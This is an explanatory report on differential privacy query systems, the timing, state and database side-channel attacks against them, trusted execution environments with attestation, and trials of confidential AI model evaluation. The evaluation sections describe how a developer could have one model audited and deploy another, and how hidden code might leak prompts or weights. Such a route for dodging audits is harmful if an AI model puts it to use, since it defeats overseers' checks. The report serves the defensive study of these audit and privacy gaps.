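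McSherry's system, PINQ, restricts analysts to a fixed set of operations, such as filtering, grouping and counting, and tracks how far each one can spread the effect of a single record. Filtering doesn't spread it, because changing one input record changes at most one output record. Grouping can change two, since the altered group counts as one item removed and another added. A count with ε = 0.1 after a grouping step therefore has a total ε of 0.2. An ordinary join, which matches records from two tables, has no limit, because one record could match any number of others, so PINQ offers only a restricted version. Before computing sums and averages, PINQ forces every value into the range from −1 to 1. PINQ has only 613 lines of code, which makes it relatively easy to check, but analysts have to rewrite their programs to use it.

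Airavat, from the University of Texas at Austin, lets an outside analyst supply the mapper, the code that processes each record separately. A trusted component then adds up the results. The analyst has to declare in advance the range of values the mapper can return. In the shop example, she might say that no customer orders more than 25 items a day. If the mapper returns 1,000 when it finds Alice's record, Airavat replaces that number with 12.5, the middle of the range, and then adds enough noise to hide a difference of 25. It doesn't tell the analyst about the replacement, since that would reveal that Alice is in the data. An honest analyst who declares the wrong range will therefore get a meaningless result without any warning.

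GUPT runs an entire program without inspecting it. Mohan, Thakurta and colleagues, in *GUPT*, describe how the system splits the records at random into separate blocks and runs the program on each one. It forces every output into a range from min to max, averages the outputs, and adds Laplace noise with the scale

(max − min) / (number of blocks × ε)

One person's record is in only one block, so it can change only one output, and only within the range. With 100 blocks, it can move the average by at most a hundredth of the range. This limit holds even if nobody can read the program, as when a developer keeps an AI model secret.

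The disadvantage is that the program never runs on all the data at once. Mohan and colleagues used a standard package to predict which of 26,733 chemical compounds cause cancer. Its predictions were 94% accurate on the full data but only 75–80% accurate under GUPT. Most of the loss came from splitting the data, since accuracy fell to 82% even without noise when the package had only one block of about 450 compounds. GUPT therefore suits large datasets, and calculations that give similar results on part of the data and on the whole. It works badly for finding rare cases, because most blocks won't contain any.

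### Leaks through time, memory and the budget

These guarantees cover the answer, but an analyst can also see how long a query takes and whether the system refuses it. In 2011, Haeberlen and colleagues showed that a malicious program can use such signals to bypass the noise entirely. They demonstrated three attacks on PINQ:

- **Running time.** The program always returns zero, but it pauses if it finds a certain person's record. The analyst ignores the noisy answer and looks at the clock.
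- **Stored state.** The program sets a shared variable when it finds the record, then returns 1 for every record after it. One person can now change the total by thousands, while the system adds only enough noise to hide a change of 1.
- **The privacy budget.** When the program finds the record, it runs an extra query that uses up some of the budget. The analyst then checks how much is left.

McSherry had acknowledged such risks, and PINQ's download page warned people not to use it on real data without further protection. Airavat resisted the budget attack because it deducts from the privacy budget before a program starts. It also blocked programs that tried to store information in shared variables, but it did so by rejecting the whole query, so an attacker could write a program that triggered a rejection only if a particular person was in the data. Airavat was vulnerable to timing attacks,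 though its developers argued that these leak very little information. Haeberlen and colleagues reply that a single bit is too much if it answers an embarrassing question about someone.

Their remedy is a system called Fuzz. Its programming language has no shared variables, which rules out the state attack. Fuzz calculates how much of the privacy budget a query will use by examining only the program, before it touches the data, so the remaining budget can't depend on anyone's record. To prevent timing attacks, it gives the program a fixed amount of time for each record. If the program finishes early, Fuzz waits. If it runs late, Fuzz stops work on that record and uses a default value the analyst chose in advance. The default lies within the range of normal results, so it doesn't increase the sensitivity. Fuzz then continues with the other records, because stopping the whole query would itself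 reveal information.

In one test, a malicious query took 1.6 seconds when a certain person was in the database and 0.3 seconds when not. Under Fuzz it took 1.1 seconds in both cases, with a difference of less than a microsecond. Ordinary queries took 2.5 to 6.8 times as long as they did without Fuzz. These tests assumed that the attacker could reach the system only over a network and could not run a program on the same machine. If the attacker can run one there, Haeberlen and colleagues consider such leaks essentially impossible to eliminate. GUPT uses similar defences, with a fixed computing time for each block.

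Later attacks targeted more ordinary parts of the software. *Side-channel attacks on query-based data anonymization* describes how researchers broke CHORUS, a differential privacy system that Uber had released as open source. CHORUS ran on a standard database, which takes shortcuts to save time. For example, many databases skip the second half of an "and" condition if the first half is false. An attacker can use the first half to check whether a particular person has a particular disease, and fill the second half with a calculation that causes an error. The error then appears only if the person has the disease. The researchers reconstructed millions of values perfectly, with a privacy budget below 1.

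The proof for the Laplace mechanism assumes that the noise can be any real number, but a computer can represent only some of them. *Are We There Yet?* (2021) explains that Ilya Mironov showed how this can reveal the true value behind a noisy answer. If the software could have produced a certain output from a true count of 213 but not from 212, that output reveals which of the two is the true count, however large the noise is.

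These attacks leave the mathematics intact, but they mean a data holder can't rely on a stated epsilon without also checking the code that generates the noise, the underlying database, and everything else the analyst can observe.

### What differential privacy leaves open

Differential privacy protects people from the consequences of contributing their own records, but not from what the data reveals about people like them. Suppose a study finds that most people who worked in a foundry for ten years have hearing loss. An insurer that knows a man worked in one for ten years can raise his premium. The study would have reached the same conclusion without his record, so the guarantee holds even though he is worse off. McSherry likewise explains that the definition doesn't guarantee that disclosures or other harm won't happen, only that taking part in the dataset won't be the cause.

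Differential privacy also doesn't hide facts about the dataset as a whole. One patient hardly affects a large hospital's death rate, so a differentially private system can publish that rate almost exactly, even if the hospital would prefer to keep it secret. OpenSAFELY's ban on results about single GP practices protects information about each practice that noise designed to protect individual patients would not.

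A data holder can protect a group of records, such as one customer's purchases, by treating them as a single record, which Airavat supports. But the noise then has to hide the whole group's effect on the answer. Protecting a GP practice with 10,000 patients would take 10,000 times as much noise in a simple count as protecting one patient, which would make most local statistics useless.

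## What does a trusted execution environment prove, and to whom?

The noise in a query system doesn't protect the records from whoever runs the server, since that person can copy them before the software adds noise, or switch the noise off. Statistical agencies avoid this problem by running their own machines. A TEE is useful when the data holder doesn't want to trust the operator, or when several parties have secrets and none of them trusts another's computer. It hides a running program's memory and provides attestation, a report signed by the chip that lets someone far away check which program is running before sending it secrets.

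Suppose a hospital wants to keep its patient records on a rented cloud server and let researchers query them through a program that returns only counts with random noise added. The hospital has read the program's code and trusts it, but doesn't trust the cloud company.

### From a secret in the chip to a decryption key

The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each processor at the factory. The processor derives a private signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Trask and colleagues point out that the arrangement fails if these secrets leak, or if the manufacturer mishandles the keys it uses to certify its chips.

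When the cloud company starts a protected virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) for the hospital, the processor creates a new key and uses it to encrypt everything the machine keeps in memory. Neither the company's software nor the hypervisor, the program that manages the virtual machines, ever gets this key, so an administrator who reads the memory sees only scrambled data.

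The hospital still doesn't know what software the company has loaded. It could be a doctored query program that saves a copy of every record. The processor therefore also records a hash of the software. A hash is a short number computed from a file, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same hash. The processor hashes the first piece of software, which hashes the next piece before starting it, and so on up to the query program.

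On Intel's processors, these hashes accumulate in a few registers that start at zero. enclaive's *Attestation Report*, a technical guide, gives the rule for updating a register:

new value = SHA-384(old value ‖ hash of the next piece)

SHA-384 is a standard hash function, and ‖ joins the two values end to end. Suppose the machine loads the core of an operating system and then its startup settings. If the company has modified the core, the register holds a wrong value after the first step, and the company can't feasibly get the right value by loading something else afterwards.

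The hospital then asks for a report and sends a random number it has never used before. The processor signs a report that contains this number, the hashes, the firmware versions, and settings such as whether the operator may debug the machine. Without the random number, the company could save a report from an honest run and present it again while running something else. The virtual machine also creates a new key pair and puts the public key in the report. If the hospital encrypts something with that key, only the machine described in the report can read it.

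The hospital checks the signature, the random number and the settings, and compares every hash with the value it expects. If everything matches, it sends the key that decrypts the patient records, which may already be on the company's disks in encrypted form. *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, explains that the key must come last because the software isn't secret before it starts, so an attacker could read any key stored inside it.

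A key management service usually does the check and sends the key automatically. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) discusses where to put this service when the secret is an AI model's weights, and the same reasoning applies to patient records. The cloud company's key service is the most convenient, but an attacker who takes over the owner's administrator account could edit the release rule and obtain the key. The owner can instead run the service on its own computer or inside a TEE, though both are harder to build.

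A release rule can also be too loose by accident. The security firm NCC Group (2025) reviewed Confidential Space, Google's TEE service for data from several parties, and warned that if a customer's rule leaves out one check, a debugging version of the system might get access to the customer's protected resources.

### Processors and GPUs

The two main processor technologies, AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, both protect whole virtual machines, so most programs can run inside without changes. On AMD's chips, a separate security processor signs the reports. According to Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation*, the security processor derives the signing key from the chip's secret and the version numbers of its firmware. A server with outdated firmware therefore signs with a different key and can't pass for an updated one. AMD leaves it to the machine's owner to decide whether to trust the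 machine, and the owner sends secrets only after accepting the report.

Intel puts a module of its own software between the hypervisor and the protected machine. According to Intel, the protected machine has to trust the processor, this module and some other Intel code, including the code that signs reports. It doesn't have to trust the server's operating system, startup firmware or administrator, or any attached device.

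Leaving out attached devices is a problem for language models, which usually run on a graphics processing unit (GPU), a separate chip connected to the processor. The GPU needs unencrypted data to compute with, and the processor doesn't protect the connection between the two chips. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) examines how NVIDIA's H100 GPU handles this. NVIDIA has published few details, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues pieced the design together from driver code, patents and experiments.

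The H100 can't form a TEE alone. It needs a virtual machine protected by a technology such as SEV-SNP or TDX. The GPU and its driver, which runs inside the virtual machine, agree on a shared secret and derive dozens of keys from it. To send data to the GPU, the virtual machine encrypts it and puts it in unprotected memory. The GPU fetches it and decrypts it into a closed-off region of its own memory. Results come back the same way. A firewall in the GPU stops the server's operator from reading the closed-off region.

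The GPU has its own signed report, based on a secret key that NVIDIA burns into the chip. Software in the virtual machine uses an NVIDIA online service to check whether any of the GPU's certificates has been revoked, then compares the measurements in the report with reference values downloaded from NVIDIA.

The hospital therefore needs evidence about both chips. It can demand both reports, or it can rely on the virtual machine to reject a fake GPU, as long as the processor's report shows the machine is running software that performs this check.

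The H100 doesn't encrypt its own memory or the direct links between GPUs, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), so a model spread over several H100s has to send its data through the host. NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, adds both kinds of encryption. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran models with up to 397 billion parameters on eight of these GPUs, usually with little loss of speed when they configured the software well. They measured only performance and took the security for granted, so their results are good evidence that a TEE can hold a large model, but not evidence of how well it keeps attackers out.

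### Why the software must be reproducible

A matching hash is only as reliable as the expected value the hospital compares it with. Suppose a developer publishes the query program's source code along with a hash. The hospital can read the code, but it can't tell whether the hash belongs to it, because the developer might have compiled a different version. As Trask and colleagues explain, the hospital then knows the software is fixed, but not which software it is.

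A reproducible build solves this problem by always turning the same source code into exactly the same file. Ordinary build tools often add details, such as the date, that make the files differ. The hospital can compile the published code, hash the result, and use that as the expected value, or rely on someone else to do so. Everyone who rebuilds the program honestly gets the same hash, so one person publishing a different hash is enough to expose a substitution.

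Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain why no party should have to trust another's build. If the owner of an AI model builds the software, the owner of the data can't rule out a hidden function that copies the data. If the cloud company builds it, the model's owner has the same worry about the weights. An attacker who breaks into the build system could compromise every party. The whole build process therefore has to be reproducible, including the steps that package the program for the TEE. Otherwise, the parties can use analysis tools to compare the finished program with its source code, which is probably slower and less conclusive.

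Cloud services don't fully support this yet. The source code of Confidential Space's operating system is public, but Trask and colleagues note that outsiders can't reproduce Google's builds, because the builds take private signing keys as inputs. ANSSI wrote in October 2025 that no cloud service let customers verify every step in the startup of a protected virtual machine. The provider often supplies the first software to run, and customers may not be able to inspect it. The processor's measurements don't include memory that the operator adds after startup, so the early software has to check whatever loads later. A hospital can avoid some of these problems by renting an entire physical server and building its own software, but this takes expert engineers.

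Customers can't rebuild the processor's lowest layers of code, because AMD and Intel keep that code secret. Trask and colleagues consider this acceptable because every customer gets the same code, so a cloud company can't single out one customer with a special version.

### Isolation and noise

Attestation shows which program is running, but not that its output is harmless. Suppose the hospital's checks all succeed, so the server is running exactly the program the hospital approved and the cloud company can't see into its memory. If the program returns exact counts, the journalist from the earlier example can still ask her two questions and learn the politician's diagnosis.

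ANSSI similarly says that a TEE won't protect an application from ordinary software flaws, such as weak passwords or database queries that let attackers insert their own commands.

Noise has the opposite weakness, since it protects only the output. In *Oblivious Sampling Algorithms for Private Data Analysis*, Sasy and Ohrimenko (2020) explain that the TEE protects the records while the program computes, and differential privacy protects them once someone sees the result. A query-only system with an untrusted operator needs both.

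People could do without a TEE by adding noise to their own data before handing it over, but the results would be much less accurate. Imagine that 100,000 phones each report a 1 or a 0, and each adds Laplace noise with ε = 1. The noise in one report has a standard deviation of about 1.4, so the noise in the total has a standard deviation of

√100,000 × 1.4 ≈ 450

If a trusted party collects the exact reports and adds noise once, the standard deviation is only 1.4. *An Algorithmic Framework For Differentially Private Data Analysis on Trusted Processors* (2018) proposes using a TEE in place of the trusted party.

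The TEE then also has to track the privacy budget. An operator who can't read the memory can still switch the machine off and on. If the program loses its record of which questions it has answered, the operator can repeat one until the noise averages out, so the system needs a record of past answers that the operator can't reset.

### Google's private analytics

*Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google combines a TEE and differential privacy in Recorder, an app for its Pixel phones that transcribes and summarises recordings. The developers wanted to know what people record, such as reminders or business meetings, without reading the transcripts. Google had introduced the underlying technique in its Gboard keyboard, as *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025)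 announced in March.

Recorder uploads some transcripts from users who have turned on the "Improve for everyone" setting. The phone first gets a public key from a key service, which runs in a TEE. The phone checks that this service is running published software, and that a public log contains both the software and the access policy for the data. The policy specifies which programs may process the upload, how many times they may use it, and the privacy settings, including epsilon. Because the log is public, Google can't show one phone a lax policy and everyone else a strict one without leaving a public record.

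The phone encrypts the transcript, attaches the policy and sends both to Google's servers. The key service later gives the decryption key only to programs that match the policy and are running in a TEE, so the phone doesn't have to stay online or check any other machine itself.

Inside the TEE, Google's open-weight language model Gemma 3 4B reads each transcript and assigns it to a category. The software resets the model after every upload, so one person's transcript can't influence how the model labels the next. Another program then limits how much each upload can add to the totals, totals each category and adds noise. Google's analysts see only the noisy totals.

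The policy doesn't specify what analysts ask the model. They could ask whether a transcript mentions a particular politician, but they would get only a total with noise added. As in Airavat, the earlier system for running outsiders' code, the guarantee comes from limiting how much one record can add to the total, whatever the model does with that record.

Google set ε = 1 for the Recorder results it published, according to *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025). This is a strict privacy setting. If each transcript counts towards one category and the system uses simple Laplace noise, most totals would be off by only one or two, so the results would lose little accuracy, at least for common categories.

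It is less clear whether this setting applies to each user or to each upload. Lagzdin and Ramage describe it as a guarantee for each user, but Cheu and colleagues write that the system treats each upload as a separate record, so developers who want a per-user guarantee have to control how often each phone uploads. If a phone sent five transcripts in five uploads, its owner's total epsilon would be about 5. Google was working on a way to group each user's uploads.

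The key service also prevents the repeated-question attack. It keeps the record of past uses in the same store as the decryption keys, so an operator who wipes the record also destroys the keys. The programs can require an update to this record before any result leaves the TEE. Google says it also deletes uploads after a set time, but outsiders can't verify this.

Cheu and colleagues also give an example of an attack that isolation can't stop. The system needs a limit on how many categories one upload can count towards. Analysts can't see the data and may not know what limit to choose, so the system estimates the 83rd percentile from a random sample of uploads and uses it as the limit for the rest.

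Suppose the operator wants to know whether Alice's encrypted upload counts only as "normal" or also as "embarrassing". The operator mixes it with 99 fake uploads, of which 82 have one category and 17 have two. When the system sorts all 100 by number of categories, the exact 83rd percentile equals Alice's number of categories. The operator would learn her secret even if every program ran correctly in a TEE. Google's system prevents this by adding noise to the percentile as well.

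The main limitation is computing power. In 2025 the system ran on AMD processors with SEV-SNP and no GPUs. The team planned to add Intel TDX and H100 GPUs to use models with more than 20 billion parameters. By June 2026 it still ran the same small model only on ordinary processors, according to Tandon in *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use*. It could process roughly 100,000 inputs in a batch, and support for GPUs and Google's own AI chips (TPUs) was still future work. This seems to be a limit of Google's system more than of TEEs in general, since Asad and Grunseid ran much larger models on Blackwell GPUs.

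Google also wants to use the system to test AI features. Lagzdin and Ramage suggest that a model inside the TEE could grade the summaries Recorder generates. Developers could then measure the summaries' accuracy on real recordings without reading any of them.

### Who must still be trusted

Everyone who relies on a TEE has to trust the company that made the chip. AMD or Intel could certify a signing key that isn't in a genuine chip, and whoever held that key could sign a false report about any software. Anyone who uses a confidential GPU also has to trust NVIDIA. Cheu and colleagues state that their system assumes the chip's manufacturer is independent of the company that runs the service. If Google moves the language model to its own TPUs, that assumption will no longer hold for the model, because Google will both design the chip and operate the service.

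Someone also has to verify the report. The hospital can do this itself, but many customers use a cloud service instead. Google Cloud's *Confidential Space security overview* describes a Google service that checks the report and issues a digital token, which then unlocks the customer's key or data. This is convenient, but the customer then trusts Google both to run the machine and to vouch for it. Trask and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own work. In Google's analytics system, the phone checks the report with Google's software, so the phone's owner depends on outside experts to inspect that software and watch the public log.

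These experts, or whoever else reviews the code, are the third group. Few hospitals will read an entire operating system, and few phone owners will read any code. If the reviewers miss a flaw in the query program, the hashes will still match, because the flawed program is the one everybody approved. Professional reviews may not cover everything. For example, NCC Group (2025) examined only selected components of Private AI Compute, Google's system for running AI models on protected TPUs.

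ANSSI advises against relying on a TEE if the cloud provider may be hostile, because of the known attacks on the hardware. Trask and colleagues argue that the provider would have to collude with the chip's manufacturer to break the protection. ANSSI has the better argument, since manufacturers exclude physical attacks from what they promise to prevent. ANSSI still recommends TEEs as an extra layer of defence. They make it harder for a dishonest employee or another customer on the same server to read the data.

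Google has since added a second layer of protection. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes a system in which phones encrypt their numbers so that the server can add them up without decrypting any of them. Even someone who broke into the TEE wouldn't see an individual phone's data. However, the method so far only computes totals. A language model on the server couldn't read encrypted transcripts this way, so Recorder would have to classify them on the phone.

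## How have models been tested on hidden prompts inside such an environment?

Recorder uses a TEE to keep users' transcripts from Google's analysts. A TEE can also keep an evaluator's questions from the developer whose model answers them. Three trials between 2024 and 2026 tested this on language models. In 2024, OpenMined, the nonprofit behind the software in the Dailymotion pilot, tried the procedure with a model and questions that were already public. In 2025, a group at Cambridge built a prototype that also ties a test result to the model users later talk to. In 2026, two outside evaluators tested one of Google's models on prompts that were secret, although they had to trust part of Google's software without verifying it.

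### The 2024 rehearsal

OpenMined ran the first trial with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* ("enclave" is another name for a TEE), by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial, in which neither the model nor the data needed protecting. Anthropic provided GPT-2, a small open model from 2019, in place of one of its own. UK AISI provided five rows of a biology dataset called CAMEL-bio in place of a confidential test. The organisers wanted to know whether two organisations could agree on a program that would use both their secrets, and how much work that would take.

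The test used PySyft, an open-source library that Beers and Toner describe as the core of OpenMined's infrastructure. Each organisation ran a PySyft server on its own machines and loaded its secret file and a mock version in the same format. A third copy of PySyft ran inside a TEE on Microsoft's Azure cloud, which combined an AMD processor with an NVIDIA H100 GPU. Before the servers could connect, both sides had to approve the route and open their firewalls to each other.

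The approval procedure is like Dailymotion's, except that two organisations hold secrets and each has a veto. A researcher from either side studies the mock model and mock questions, then writes an evaluation program in Python. She submits it with policies on what it may take in, what it may send out and how it may run. Reviewers at both organisations read the code and policies. PySyft checks the TEE automatically, and the reviewers can also verify its attestation themselves.

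If both sides approve, they sign the code, and the researcher can start the run. The TEE receives the real model and the real questions over encrypted connections, runs the program, and sends the result to the parties named in the policies, which in the pilot meant only the researcher. The TEE then deletes whatever is left and shuts down. Both organisations get a log of every action in the project.

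With everyone on one call, all this took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files into the TEE, running the program and returning the results took 71 seconds of that, and people spent the rest preparing and approving the test. Half an hour is probably close to the minimum, because the reviewers had only five rows of data, a well-known model and no secrets that a mistake could expose. The organisers had also meant to measure how long each organisation needed to get internal permission for the pilot, but they published no figure. Getting permission may well have taken much longer than the call.

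The participants complained about the amount of technical detail. They wanted something like a web browser's padlock icon, which shows that a connection is secure without making anyone read the certificates.

A more serious problem was that the reviewers had to read and sign all the code, so they could see GPT-2's full architecture. This does no harm with a public model, but testing a secret one would require a way for reviewers to approve code without reading all of it.

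### Linking a test result to the model in use

Even when a test is perfectly confidential, a developer can have one model tested and offer the public another, either deliberately, by submitting an unusually careful version, or accidentally, by deploying the wrong file. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) use TEEs to catch both. Their design has three steps, called prepare, audit and inference.

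The prepare step is optional. If a TEE has too little memory for the full model, the developer can shrink the model by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. The developer checks the TEE's attestation and uploads the model, encrypted so that only that TEE can read it. The TEE makes the smaller model, computes a hash of each version, and signs a statement that the smaller one came from the original. It sends the smaller model back to the developer in encrypted form and publishes the statement in a public log.

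For the audit step, the auditor and a regulator first agree on the test code and the questions. The developer and the auditor then each check a fresh TEE and upload their encrypted files. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, a restricted area that keeps a program from interfering with the software around it. Only one overall result comes out. The TEE publishes the result in the log with a signed record that connects three things:

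hash of the model + hash of the test code and questions → result

The hashes identify the model and the test without revealing either. Nobody can later claim the result for a different model, or pretend that it came from a harder test. (The pseudocode in the paper's appendix signs only the two hashes, which would let someone swap the result, but the main text includes the result in the record, so this is probably a slip.)

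The inference step happens when people use the model. Another TEE downloads the records from the log, and the developer uploads its model. The TEE hashes the model and shuts down if the hash doesn't match the record. A user can check this TEE's attestation before sending an encrypted prompt. She gets back the answer and a signed receipt, which contains the hash of the model, her prompt, the answer and the audit result. If the answer is harmful, she can take the receipt to a regulator and prove which model produced the answer and how that model had scored. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use the same method after an accident to show in court that the car was running the model that had passed the audit.

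This is a real improvement on testing alone, but it would be a heavy burden for the developer, which would have to serve its users from TEEs. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so every update needs a new audit. If the developer has the small version audited but serves the full one, the score is for a slightly different model from the one people use.

### What the Cambridge prototype cost

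Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a kind of TEE without a GPU. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, on three public benchmarks, so again neither the model nor the prompts were secret. The benchmarks were MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (summarizing news articles) and ToxicChat (prompts meant to provoke toxic answers). They sent 500 prompts from each benchmark to four set-ups. Three ran a version of the model with 4-bit weights, and the fourth, which used a GPU, ran the 16-bit version.

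| | TEE, 4 cores | No TEE, 4 cores | No TEE, 8 cores | No TEE, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers on ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

With the same number of cores, the model ran only about 10% slower inside the TEE than outside. But the price per token more than doubled, because the TEE can use only some of the machine's cores and the customer pays for all of them.

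Most of the gap between the TEE and the GPU comes from running a language model on an ordinary processor. By Schnabl and colleagues' prices, running the model in the TEE costs about 48 times as much as running it on the GPU. They report a ratio of 21.7 for their prototype, but that figure is for the processor without the TEE. A 300-word answer takes more than three minutes in the TEE, compared with about two seconds on the GPU.

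The test scores matter more for an auditor. With 500 questions, chance alone can move an accuracy score by about four points either way, so the three results on ordinary processors don't differ meaningfully. The model on the GPU scored 7.5 points higher than the one in the TEE, a larger gap that Schnabl and colleagues attribute to the GPU's higher precision and longer context (the amount of text the model can process at once). About one in ten answers from the model in the TEE was in the wrong format, and its accuracy rises to 57.4% if those answers are excluded. Shrinking a model to fit inside a TEE can therefore distort a test, though the TEE itself doesn't seem to.

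The hardware also has to be trustworthy, and in this prototype Amazon supplies both the cloud and the TEE. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on TEEs from several makers, so that people who distrust one maker can rely on another's record. This would make a false result harder to pass off, but every TEE would hold the model and the questions, so a single broken one could leak them.

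### Secret prompts for a Google model

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the third trial for Google DeepMind on 27 August 2026. "Double-blind" here means that the evaluator can't see the model's weights and the developer can't see the evaluator's prompts. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, whose weights are not public. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, tested it first, followed by Singapore's AI Safety Institute.

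AVERI used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from MLCommons. Trask and colleagues explain in their technical report on the trial that the prompts came from the benchmark's reserve set, which no model had processed, so no developer's logs could contain them. The suppliers of the prompts worked under strict confidentiality, and MLCommons didn't share the prompts widely even within the working groups that define the benchmark's hazards. The prompts covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's institute used its own private prompts to try to get the model to produce content that would be harmful in Singapore's context.

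The tests ran in Confidential Space on one Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor protected by TDX and one H100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. Google's model server exchanged data with the other software through a Unix domain socket, which connects programs on the same machine without using a network.

The paper sets out a procedure with seven steps:

1. The developer gathers its weights and its inference code (the program that runs the model). The evaluator gathers its prompts and its scoring code. Both confirm that they want to go ahead.
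2. One party starts a TEE with a GPU and pays for it. This party can switch the machine off, but has no other special power over it.
3. Each party asks the TEE for a signed hash of its software.
4. If the two sides' programs have to fit together closely, each side uploads a mock model or a mock test for the other to practise on. They can skip this step when the model has a standard interface.
5. Each party uploads its real files and its code, and may black out parts of the code.
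6. Each party receives the other's code, with a signed confirmation that the blacked-out parts use only permitted functions. It then approves or rejects the code.
7. Once both have approved, the TEE runs the code and releases the result to one party or both, as they agreed when they submitted it.

Most of this follows the 2024 pilot, but the blacked-out code is new. It is meant to solve the problem that the pilot exposed with GPT-2's architecture.

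### Approving code that nobody can read

The simplest joint computations don't require hidden code, because only the inputs are secret. Trask and colleagues give the example of two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. They can agree on a short public program that compares two numbers. Each checks that a TEE is running exactly this program, then sends it their balance. The TEE returns the name of the richer one, deletes the numbers and shuts down.

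An AI developer keeps its inference code secret because the code reveals how the model is built. An evaluator's scoring code can reveal its methods too. If neither side may read the other's code, the evaluator can't tell whether the developer's program copies every prompt to an outside server.

The proposed answer is an allow-list of functions that hidden code may use. A language model mostly multiplies and adds large tables of numbers, using functions that anyone can read in public libraries such as PyTorch and JAX. The developer's secret is which functions it uses, in what order and on tables of what size. The developer can therefore black out that part of its program, and a tool called syft-restrict checks that the hidden lines call only functions on the list, which permits adding two tables but not opening a network connection. This lets the evaluator know, without learning how the model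 is built, that the hidden lines have no means of sending the prompts away.

The evaluator can hide parts of its own code in the same way, but this needs a stricter list of allowed functions. Because the evaluator reads the results, its hidden code could steal the weights without a network connection by copying them into the results. Trask and colleagues therefore want the list to exclude functions that leak the developer's secrets, though they don't explain how to identify such functions. Multiplication is harmless in most programs, but a program with access to the weights could multiply them by one and return them.

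### What AVERI had to accept

In the Gemini test, the allow-list couldn't cover all the code because Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite uses some of Google's own versions of basic operations, which are not in any public library. Trask and colleagues thought replacing them would take too much engineering work for the project, so some of Google's code was neither open to inspection nor limited to the list. The team told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted the arrangement.

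The most important gap in the trial is that the allow-list relies on every program consisting of public building blocks once it is taken apart far enough. That is least likely to be true of the companies whose models most need outside testing, since they have the money and the motive to write faster building blocks of their own. No trial has yet combined secret code with a complete check on a commercial model. The reviewers in 2024 could check all the code because none of it was secret, and in 2026 AVERI gave up part of the check, which let Google keep its code secret.

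Google's unchecked code ran in the same TEE as the prompts. Whether it could have sent them out depends on how tightly the surrounding software confined it, and the paper has little on this apart from the local socket. The Cambridge design instead treats the model's code as untrusted and runs it in a sandbox, so the auditor could concentrate on inspecting the sandbox. That seems more practical for a company like Google. But Schnabl and colleagues tested only a public model with public code, so their sandbox was not tested against hostile code.

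The trial also gave AVERI only limited means to check the TEE. Google publishes the expected hashes for Confidential Space's operating system, and outsiders have validated its build process, but the builds aren't reproducible. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report, so the company that developed the model and ran the cloud was vouching for the software on it.

These three roles undermine the usual argument for TEEs, that a cloud company could break the protection only by colluding with the chip's manufacturer. In this trial, a dishonest Google might not have needed Intel's help, since its own service could have approved the wrong software. Trask and colleagues set a stricter standard for such tests. Every layer above the chipmaker's firmware should be reproducible, and no participant should have to rely on another participant's check or a central service. By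 that standard, the Gemini tests were only partly double-blind.

The public announcements claim more than the technical evidence supports. Isaac and colleagues write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", and OpenMined likewise writes that Google DeepMind was unable to see them. The prompts didn't pass through Google's ordinary API, so an accidental leak into training data was much less likely. This is good protection if a company is careless but honest. But AVERI couldn't rule out a deliberate leak, so it still had to rely on Google's word that there wasn't one.

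Google risked less than the evaluators because the TEE was in its own cloud, so the weights never left its infrastructure. The 2024 pilot used Microsoft's cloud, which belonged to neither side. Running the Gemini test on a neutral cloud would have been a stronger test of how well the weights were protected. If the neutral host or AVERI had also verified the attestation, Google would have had only one role in the test instead of three.

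All the published accounts of the trial come from people who took part, and nobody without a stake in it has published an examination of the set-up. People from Google, OpenMined, AVERI, MLCommons and Singapore's institute helped write the paper, and Google was an early funder of OpenMined. The paper describes the gaps openly, though, which makes the rest of its account easier to believe.

### Who read the answers

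A diagram in the paper shows only aggregate figures leaving the TEE, but in AVERI's test the model's outputs left it too. AVERI encrypted the prompts before the test and decrypted the outputs afterwards for its staff to judge. An evaluator is supposed to see how the model behaves, so this isn't a leak. But this means the TEE hid the prompts only from Google. MLCommons still had to trust AVERI's staff with its reserve prompts, much as the operators of a data enclave trust approved researchers.

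The paper doesn't describe any random noise. AVERI didn't need it because it already had the prompts. Noise could matter if Google received a score, but the paper doesn't specify whether it did.

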